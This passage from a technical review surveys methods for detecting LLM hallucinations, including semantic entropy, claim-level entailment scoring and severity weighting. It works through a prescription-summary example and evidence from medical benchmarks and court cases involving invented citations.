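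Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples in addition to a model's default answer and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested detectors separately on self-consistent and unstable errors, with four models and two sets of questions. Semantic entropy distinguished unstable errors from correct answers with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROCs were between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

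That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, since the test included only errors with no spread and compared them with correct answers that sometimes had some. The results for other methods are more informative. Scores based on token probability fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, and scores for probes trained and tested on the same set of questions fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Errors that a model repeats are therefore also harder to detect from its probabilities and activations.

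Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Unstable errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If the trend continues in larger models, which they did not test, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROCs on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when training and test questions came from the same set. But a second model that reads the same outdated patient record may well copy the same wrong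 dose.

Farquhar and colleagues had already answered the objection that their method misses consistent errors. They designed it to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names G12D. They exclude errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward, all of which they think need other methods. Because their tests counted every kind of error, they regard the reported AUROCs as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer from the method's success that confabulations made up a large part of the errors.

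This is a good defence of the method as a detector of confabulations, but an error that isn't a confabulation can harm a patient just as much. A high score gives an overseer a reason to check the answer, while a low score shows only that the model would probably give the same answer again.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

An error can also become stable partway through a long answer. A model that wrongly writes that a patient's dose went up to 40 mg may then invent a reason for the increase. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this snowballing in 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The AI model Claude, using web search, labelled each claim in the models' answers as supported or unsupported.

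Larger models started their answers more accurately, but their error rates rose more in relative terms. On one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose over the answer from 63% to about 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model, a relative increase of 14%. For the largest, it rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The largest model was still far more accurate at the end, so the paper's title is true only of the relative decline. Errors also clustered. In Qwen3-8B answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one.

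To explain the clustering, Chakrabarti compares the model's probability for each candidate token, p_M, with that of a stronger reference model, p_O. The difference in log-probability is δ = log p_M − log p_O, and its average square, weighted by p_M, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\delta]^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

The risk term depends on the reference model, so the first model's probabilities alone are not enough to compute it. At the first unsupported claim, the first model's token entropy and the risk both rise sharply. The rise in entropy halves within one token, but the rise in risk (measured as a standard deviation) takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. In between, the first model's probabilities look confident but still diverge from the reference model's.

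Chakrabarti predicted that semantic entropy would miss errors that follow an earlier error, and tested this on four Qwen3 models. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored 28–34% lower on average than the first unsupported claim in an answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first ones.

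The paper calls semantic entropy "blind" to these claims, which is too strong because the score falls by only a third. The test also compares unsupported claims only with each other. Without scores for nearby supported claims, it cannot show whether the method became worse at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones.

Some of the drop may come from how the test adapts semantic entropy to single claims. The test samples 25 new answers to the original prompt, classifies each as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the claim, and computes the entropy over those three categories. If none of the 25 mentions an invented reason for a dose increase, all of them are neutral and the entropy is zero, no matter how high the model's uncertainty was. Chakrabarti does not claim to have built a better detector and leaves a direct comparison open.

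A further experiment gives better evidence that the risk term matters. Chakrabarti altered the token probabilities during generation to reduce the variance of δ while keeping its mean fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% on six models. The procedure requires the stronger model to run alongside the first, so these figures are an upper limit on what a practical version could achieve.

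### Answers longer than a sentence

Semantic entropy works best when an answer makes a single point. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of groups they formed. Longer answers contain more details, and a difference in any one detail is enough to put two answers in different groups. When each of ten answers forms its own group, the count-based score is always 2.30, so it cannot rank those questions by uncertainty.

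The prescription summary would have this problem. Ten samples might agree on the drug, the dose and the last renewal, and differ only in whether they mention her blood pressure. They would still fall into separate groups, and the high score would not show that the dose was stable. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not solve this, because the new sentence may state a different fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long texts into claims and score the answers to questions about each claim. Grouping an agent's actions instead requires a rule for when two tool calls are equivalent.

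## Scores on single claims

Claim-level methods aim to show which statement in an answer is doubtful, without the noise that wording adds to token scores. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe three stages that most of these methods share:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. Software gives each claim a confidence score.
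3. Software combines the scores into one number for the answer, usually their average, or uses them to remove doubtful claims.

The methods differ mainly in the second stage. Most compare the claim with other text from the same model, on the assumption that fabricated claims vary more across a model's outputs than accurate ones do.

### Support from resampled answers

The simplest scorer measures how many other answers to the same request contain the claim. Software sends the request to the model m more times. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares the claim s with each sampled answer y_j. The score is the average probability of entailment, p_e:

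$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

One variant replaces p_e with 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability of contradiction. The two versions differ when a sample doesn't mention the claim. Suppose the renewal agent writes a five-claim summary that gives the wrong dose, 40 mg, and the software draws ten more summaries from the same record. The table treats each verdict as certain.

| Claim in the summary | Samples that state it | Samples that contradict it | Silent samples | Entailment | Non-contradiction |
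|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dose is 40 mg once a day | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Last renewal 90 days ago | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Blood pressure under control | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| No interactions | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The dose stands out on both scores. The blood pressure claim also scores lower on entailment, but only because four samples left it out. Non-contradiction doesn't penalize omissions, but it would give a perfect score to an invented detail that no other sample mentioned. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims better than non-contradiction did, but they tested encyclopaedic answers, where a detail missing from the other samples may well be invented. In a 90-token summary, a detail may be missing only for lack of space.

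In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this scorer because methods that compare whole answers tend to find all long answers similar. They scored sentences with a third variant, p_e/(p_e + p_c), which ignores the neutral verdict. On biographies, the resulting uncertainty correlated with the share of true claims at −0.60 for GPT-4 and −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On questions about diseases, the correlation was −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and −0.71 for Yi-34B. Splitting the sentences into claims improved the results.

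Zhang and colleagues also tried matching each sentence to the sentence in each sample that best supported it, since entailment models may struggle with long passages. Matching claim to claim works in the same way, with C_j for the set of claims in sample j:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{s' \in C_j} p_e(s', s)$$

Matching claims takes a lot of computation, because the software must compare each claim in the answer with every claim in every sample. With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, that makes 6,250 comparisons, so Bouchard and colleagues tested matching only on sentences.

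Graph-based scorers use the same verdicts differently. The software collects all the distinct claims from all the answers and draws a link between a claim and each answer that entails it. The number of links at a claim, divided by the number of answers, is just the entailment score again. Closeness centrality also takes account of the rest of the graph. With S for the set of distinct claims and dist for the number of links on the shortest path, it is

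$$C(s) = \frac{m + 2(|S| - 1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} \mathrm{dist}(s, v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, reached when the claim is one link from each of the m answers and two links from every other claim. A claim scores higher if the answers that contain it also contain many of the other claims, and lower if it appears only in an unusual answer.

### Questions about each claim

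Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long texts by having a language model write, for each claim, a question that the claim answers. The original model then answers the question several times, and the method measures how far the answers agree. This removes the influence of the surrounding text, which may have pushed the model towards a particular claim.

Bakman and colleagues tested three ways of applying ordinary uncertainty scores to claims. Scoring the claim as a reply to the original request worked worst. Scoring it as a reply to a new question written for that claim worked better. The best method was to have the model answer the new question afresh, score that answer, and treat the claim as highly uncertain if the answer disagreed with it. Averaging over several questions per claim nearly always helped. The scores still predicted errors noticeably less well than they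 did for short trivia answers.

Small claims often lead to bad questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, including "comedian" and "writer", while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The full sentence lists all her professions, so it leads to a better question. The claim that a patient takes lisinopril has the same problem if she also takes other medicines.

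### Claim-conditioned probability

The methods above all need extra samples or answers. Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, instead works on the token probabilities of the original answer and tries to remove the doubt about wording and topic. For each word in a claim, the software takes the ten most likely words at that position and substitutes each in turn. An entailment model compares each altered text with the original. The score for word x_j, with x_j^k as the k-th alternative, is

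$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

Synonyms count in both sums, so doubt about wording has no effect. Neutral alternatives, which would have begun a different kind of claim, are excluded from both. Only contradictory alternatives lower the score. Function words such as "the" automatically score 1. The uncertainty of the claim is 1 minus the product of its word scores.

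In the sentence "The patient takes lisinopril at a dose of 40 mg every day", suppose the model gave "40" a probability of 0.54, "10" 0.36, and "one", as in "one tablet", 0.10. The score for "40" leaves out "one" and is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. If the model was split 60–40 between "every" and "each", the score for "every" is 1, because both words mean the same thing. If all the other words also score 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, all of it from the dose.

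On biographies from four models, claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, while the best competing score for each model had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.64. On 100 claims that people had checked, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia. This is encouraging for a method without access to any source, but 100 claims is a small sample.

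Resampling takes more computation but gives a stronger signal. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) ran both methods on five open models. Entailment by resampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.85 on biographies and 0.73 on questions about a wide range of topics, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 for claim-conditioned probability.

### How the scorers compare

Bouchard and colleagues compared the sampling-based scorers on two datasets, one with 500 requests for biographies and the other with 400 questions on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since surpassed all five. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every claim and sentence against the relevant Wikipedia article.

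The table gives each scorer's range of AUROCs across the five models, using the scorer's best version for each model. The last column gives the number of extra model calls for an answer with 25 claims in five sentences, calculated from each scorer's formula for these calls.

| Scorer | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment by samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
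| Claims, graph centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Claims, questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Sentences, entailment by samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 | 10 |
| Sentences, matching | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Sentences, questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 | 65 |

Graph centrality had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over simple entailment was always less than 0.01. It also had an advantage because there were five versions to choose from. Simple entailment is therefore the sensible default. The question-based scorer performed worst on claims and required by far the most computation. Asking the model how confident it was in each claim gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69.

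Claim scores beat sentence scores in all ten combinations, but the claim and sentence tests used different labels. A sentence with five facts is wrong if any one of them is wrong, so only 35–58% of sentences counted as correct, compared with 65–79% of claims. The sentence labels were also less reliable. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences. Claim scores may therefore have done better partly because claims are easier to grade.

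Five samples are nearly as good as ten for entailment, since using more than five usually added less than 0.01 to the AUROC. The scores are not well calibrated, with expected calibration errors between 0.10 and 0.17. A threshold chosen on one of the two datasets worked almost as well on the other, but often failed when used with a different scorer.

A score can also have a high AUROC over many answers but fail within each one. If a model writes confidently and accurately about famous people, and hesitantly and inaccurately about obscure ones, a score can separate true claims from false ones overall without identifying the false claim in any given biography. A pharmacist checking a single summary needs a score that can identify the false claims in that summary.

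Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, therefore measure AUROC both across answers and within them. Their benchmark uses tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices, so no language model has to judge the results. Across more than 50 models, confidence often failed to separate correct from incorrect units at the smallest level, such as one number in a matrix, but was more informative for whole lines. Claims and sentences show the opposite pattern, though the benchmark mainly tests token-based confidence on structured outputs, not entailment on prose. The result is still evidence against assuming that a finer unit always gives a better ranking.

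### Claims that depend on earlier claims

The snowballing errors that Chakrabarti studied can also mislead entailment scores. If a model gets a person's profession wrong, other samples may repeat both the mistake and the career invented to match it. Fan and colleagues designed their method for such cases. They draw five answers, split them into claims, and ask the same model up to three questions about each claim in a fresh session. The model then estimates what percentage of its new answers contradict that claim or earlier ones. This percentage adjusts the claim's entailment score. Contradictions of earlier claims also affect the score, but they count less the further back those claims are.

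Averaged across six models, AUROC was 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for plain entailment and 0.841 for closeness centrality. On the broader set of topics, it was 0.740, compared with 0.723 and 0.714. Questions seem to work better as a supplement to resampling than as a replacement for it.

The method has stronger support than the explanation that errors spread from earlier claims to later ones. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation on four models, and switching off the influence of earlier claims lowered the average on biographies only from 0.856 to 0.849. Most of the gain came from checking each claim separately. These checks also take a lot of computation, since 9,035 claims for GPT-4o required 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers.

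In the prescription example, the fresh session would need the patient's record, so an outdated entry there could still mislead every answer.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

Software can use claim scores to edit an answer as well as to flag parts of it. It removes every claim that scores below a threshold, and a language model rewrites the answer from the remaining claims. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy also rose by varying amounts for the other models and on the other dataset.

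The software also deletes many true claims. Of every 100 claims in those biographies, 72 were true. The software kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it deleted roughly 27 true claims to remove 23 false ones. Readers cannot see that anything is missing. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text seems more confident and may encourage people to rely on it too much, so their software also provides the original answer and the score of every claim.

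*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to make the selection itself. The model lists its claims as it reasons and states its confidence in each, so that it can leave the doubtful ones out of its answer. Leaving a doubtful date out of a biography is usually harmless, but in the prescription summary, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the wrong dose and leave the next doctor with no dose.

### Different ways to split the same text

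All of these results depend on how the text is split. The instructions that Bouchard and colleagues gave their splitting model include a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins that is split into eight claims. Three of these are that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the sentence had the year wrong, one of the eight claims would be false, whereas three would be false if it had his role wrong. This repetition affects both the measured accuracy and the average confidence, even though the text contains one mistake in either case.

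Two of the authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. Only one misrepresented the answer, and the splitting model had missed three claims. Another 13, or 3%, made sense only with the surrounding text. Though rare, such claims can have serious consequences. For example, the claim "Her dose is 40 mg once a day" does not name the drug, lisinopril. If the patient also takes 40 mg of atorvastatin, a cholesterol medicine, every sample that mentions this could seem to support the claim. The wrong lisinopril dose would then get a high confidence score.

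Splitting also takes time. Fadeeva and colleagues reported that their score added only 3–8% to running time, but that figure excludes the time needed to extract the claims and match them to the original text. Matching failed for about 5% of one model's claims because the splitting model used different words or returned a refusal.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2025) replaces the splitting model with fixed rules. The rules start a new piece at a punctuation mark or a common function word, such as "at" or "of", unless the word before it was also one. This takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answer, and every piece is an exact run of tokens. But the pieces are often not claims in the ordinary sense. The rules would split "The patient takes lisinopril at a dose of 40 mg" into "The patient takes lisinopril", "at a dose" and "of 40 mg", and the last of these is neither true nor false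 by itself.

They used this program to build a benchmark of 4,873 answers with 20,751 labelled pieces, in English, French, Spanish and German. The answers came from four small open models and averaged about 25 tokens. Claim-conditioned probability, adapted to read eight tokens on either side of each token, did best, with an AUROC of 0.77. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct pieces, it caught 48% of the incorrect ones. It added 124% to generation time. Plain token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 and added 0.5%, including the time to split the answers into pieces. The 124% is far above the earlier estimate of 3–8%, though the two tests used different hardware, answer lengths and versions of the method.

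Results on real long answers could be worse. Dentan and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label every piece, and discarded any answer in which the two models disagreed about a piece. This removed about a quarter of the answers and 39% of the pieces. Their totals imply that the discarded answers averaged about 8.5 pieces, twice as many as the answers they kept. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the longer and more debatable cases. Two people who labelled the same 100 answers before the filtering also disagreed on some pieces, so unreliable labelling by the models doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

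### The cost of longer answers

In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, answers of roughly 80 to 156 words contained 22 to 32 claims on average. Comparing 25 claims with ten samples takes 250 entailment checks, while comparing five sentences takes 50. An answer twice as long needs about twice as many checks, each against a sample that is also about twice as long. The number of model calls also doubles with the question-based scorer.

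*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by varying how finely it splits the text. It uses the entailment model's neutral results to distinguish irrelevant text from uncertain text, which avoids unnecessary checks. It also groups claims by topic and gives the groups different weights in the overall score. The method took about 60% less time than splitting everything into claims, and its scores still correlated well with factual accuracy.

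### The dose and the patient's age

Scoring each claim in the five-claim summary takes little work and shows which one is weak. The entailment scores average 0.72, but the claim about the dose scores only 0.3. Using the lowest score instead of the average would also flag the problem. Bouchard and colleagues found that the lowest score predicted the overall share of true claims less well than the average did, but they still suggest it for high-risk uses, where one unsupported claim matters more than average accuracy.

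Suppose the summary also gives the patient's age as 67, when she is 57. Three of the ten samples repeat the error, five give the right age and two leave it out. The age then gets an entailment score of 0.3, the same as the dose. Correcting either claim would raise the average by the same amount. A pharmacist with time to check only one of them would have no reason to choose the dose based on the scores. Any threshold low enough to accept the wrong age would also accept the wrong dose.

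## How much harm a wrong or missing claim does in medicine and law

A wrong dose could harm a patient far more than a wrong age, even if claim scores rate the two as equally doubtful. Several research teams have asked doctors to grade errors in medical text by the harm they could cause. In law, the evidence comes instead from what happened in more than two thousand court matters where invented claims reached a judge.

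### Clinicians' grades of errors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 configurations (mostly different prompts) on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript for hallucinations (statements the transcript didn't support) and omissions of clinically relevant information, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

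| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were nine times as common, so they made up 77% of the major errors. About a third of the major omissions concerned the patient's background, including past illnesses, medicines and allergies.

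These totals mix good prompts with bad ones. One configuration, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

The NOHARM benchmark covers newer models and tests medical advice instead of summaries. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. It lists 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, each rated from 1 to 9 by three physicians. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. The harm is mild for actions rated 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9.

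The 2026 version of the study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

The marking may inflate that share. A language model checks each answer against the list of actions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often marks an action as missing when the answer implies the action without stating it. Many of the omissions also concern counselling and follow-up, which the models being tested may not treat as part of the question.

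However, *IatroBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, shows the same imbalance. Average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while average harm from commission never exceeded 0.61. Claude Opus graded the answers and also had the lowest omission harm, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the ranking of models.

### Errors with no text to score

Wu and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical system recommending nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, even though its output would contain no false claims.

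An omission leaves no token or claim to score, so a renewal summary that omits the enalapril allergy could have perfect confidence scores on all five claims. The reader has no warning either, because an incomplete summary can look just like a complete one.

Software can still look for omissions if it can compare the summary with something, such as a list of required items. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system for heart failure patients that turns each item on a fixed list for the disease into a question to answer from the record. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) applies a similar idea to mental-health chatbots, using rules that check whether a reply contains the required resources and count unclear cases as missing. A list works only for items its writers thought of, but any sensible list for prescriptions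 would include drug allergies.

A prompt can also turn a possible omission into a claim. In one series of tests, Asgari and colleagues added style rules that included an instruction to state whether the patient has drug allergies. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to 0 over the series, but they changed several things at once, so this instruction may account for only a little of the drop. The instruction also helps with measuring uncertainty, because a summary that would otherwise omit an allergy might instead say "no known drug allergies", a false claim that a claim scorer can check.

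Software could also find missing claims by checking the chosen summary against other samples from the same model. Suppose the chosen summary omits the enalapril allergy, but seven of ten other samples mention it. Graph-based claim scorers already collect the claims from every sample, so they could flag the omission. This fails if the model overlooks the allergy every time, just as consistency scores fail when a model repeats the same error.

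Comparing the summary with the record avoids that problem but creates another, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out. In the tests by Asgari and colleagues, only 0.6% of transcript sentences were major omissions, so a program that reported every missing sentence would be useless. A useful program has to estimate harm before it can classify a missing sentence as an omission. For a false claim, by contrast, software can estimate the chance of error first and the harm afterwards.

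### Invented citations in court

AI hallucinations have turned up in 2,203 court matters, according to a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), and more than half of these matters (1,264) date from 2026. Newer models have not reliably reduced the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case or belonged to a case with a different name. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 invented ones on average.

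The harmful unit could be the citation, the argument that rests on it or the whole filing, and courts have acted on all of these. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer, maintains a database of such decisions that includes the following examples from November 2025:

- A tribunal in British Columbia refused to consider fraud claims because the Act they relied on doesn't exist.
- A federal court in Washington State struck out a filing and imposed a $100 penalty.
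- A federal court in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 over three invented cases and complained about the time it had spent investigating them.
- Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had used two false quotations.

False citations can end an entire lawsuit. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case in which a lawyer had filed false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

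For the client, the unit of harm is usually the argument. An argument supported by three real cases still holds if a fourth is invented, but it fails if the invented case is its only support. For the lawyer, the unit is closer to the whole filing, because whoever signs it is responsible for all of it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a Florida rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings. One invented citation breaks such a rule even if the argument didn't need it, and it wastes the time of the court and the other side.

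Checking that each case exists is therefore necessary but not enough, because a real case may not support the point a lawyer cites it for. A judge who recognises the name may also be less likely to look it up. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 search for them with access to legal databases. GPT-5 caught 84% of the planted errors overall, including 83% of misrepresented holdings but only 53% of wrong page references. Its F1 score of 55% implies that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms.

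*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides 3,396 claims about what court decisions say and has models judge whether the full text of the decision supports each one. This matches the harm to the client better because it tests the statement the argument rests on. It would still miss some dangerous inventions, such as false claims about the facts of a case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT, which checking legal authorities would not have caught.

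Court records show only the errors that somebody noticed. If a misdescribed holding persuaded a judge and nobody noticed, it would not appear in the database, but it might do more damage than any error that does.

### Weighting each claim by its harm

Severity weighting combines the chance that a claim is wrong with the harm it would do. The risk from claim j is

$$r_j = u_j \, w_j^{\,p}$$

where u_j is the probability of error, w_j is a harm grade, and the exponent p controls how much more the high grades count. With p = 1, the risk is just the probability multiplied by the grade.

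Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, use a version of this formula to check answers to veterinary questions. One language model call grades each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The grade assumes that the claim is wrong and that a vet acts on it, so it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Another call decides whether the cited source supports the claim, with v_j equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a passage is the share of its total harm weight that has support:

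$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}\,(1 - v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}}$$

Kartáč and colleagues set p to 2.426 so that grade 5 claims have half of the total weight when all five grades are equally common. A grade 5 claim then counts about 50 times as much as a grade 1 claim.

The table applies both versions of the risk formula to the prescription summary, including the wrong age. The chance of error is 1 minus the entailment score from the earlier example, which is only a rough substitute for a probability. The harm grades are invented for illustration.

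| Claim | Chance of error | Harm grade | Risk with p = 1 | Risk with p = 2.426 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril | 0.0 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dose is 40 mg once a day | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 | 34.7 |
| Last renewal 90 days ago | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure under control | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| No interactions | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Age is 67 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The dose now ranks well above the age, so a pharmacist with time for one check would know to check the dose. Replacing 1 − v_j with the chance of error gives the whole summary a score of 0.69. Correcting the dose would raise it to 0.89, while correcting the age would raise it only to 0.71.

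The choice of a second check is less clear because it depends on the weights. With p = 1 it would be the age, and with the steeper weights it would be the interactions. The grades rank the claims by harm, but they don't show whether a grade of 5 is two and a half times as bad as a grade of 2 or nine times as bad. Multiplying the grades by probabilities requires knowing that ratio.

Weighting also can't flag a claim whose estimated chance of error is zero, such as a wrong dose that every sample repeats. One remedy is to give even the most confident claims a small chance of error, based on how often such claims have turned out to be wrong. With a minimum chance of 0.02, the claim about lisinopril would have a risk of 1.0 on the steeper scale, higher than the renewal date's.

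The table has no row for the missing allergy. To add one, the software would need a list of required items, an estimate of the chance that each is wrongly absent, and a grade for the harm of leaving it out. Wu and colleagues' physicians gave grades of this kind when they rated the actions an answer should include.

### Who sets the grades, and whether they agree

Researchers weight severe harm differently. The most harmful grade counts 24 times as much as the mildest in NOHARM and about 50 times as much in VetScore. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which tests uncertainty scores on questions about medical images, tries ratios of 4 and 9. None of these ratios is based on measured injuries. Wu and colleagues chose the NOHARM weights because the ranking of models was stable around those values.

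Clinicians usually assign the grades, and how much they agree depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement. Wu and colleagues report agreement on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing, even though these mean mild, moderate and severe harm on their scale. The ratings were identical or nearly so on 84% of the actions, which is a stricter and more reassuring figure. Wu and colleagues also label an error severe only if all three physicians did.

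Kartáč and colleagues measured agreement among veterinary experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts scored 0.62 on whether a source supported a claim, but only 0.47 on how harmful the claim could be. Part of such a gap may not matter. If one vet grades every claim a point higher than another, they agree less but still rank the claims in the same order. Kartáč and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate each grader's strictness along with each claim's potential harm.

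Practice and clear definitions seem to help reviewers agree on how severe an error is. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, had reviewers grade errors in 36 generated discharge summaries. After two rounds, agreement on severity was good, though the summaries covered only four patients. Their method also grades how easily a reader would detect an error. This matters in law too, where an invented case is easier to expose than a subtly misdescribed one.

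Nobody can convene a panel to grade how harmful each error in a new summary would be, so a working system needs grades that are set in advance or produced by a model. For prescription summaries with fixed fields, a pharmacist could grade errors in dose, allergies and age once, and the system could reuse those grades. Some grades would still need to vary with the patient, since an error in age matters more when the drug has an age limit.

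### Tests of uncertainty scores against severity

Few studies have tested whether uncertainty scores work as well on severe errors as on mild ones. Studies rarely grade the harm from errors at all. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* provides the most direct test. It assigned each type of question a low, moderate or high harm tier, then calculated how much of the weighted workload a system could answer while keeping the weighted error rate at or below 20%. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, that share roughly halved for every uncertainty score on one dataset and rose slightly on another, but the ranking of the scores barely changed. A developer could therefore reasonably choose a score using unweighted errors, but would need to set the threshold again using the weights. The evidence is limited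 because a language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers, not a clinical panel, reviewed them.

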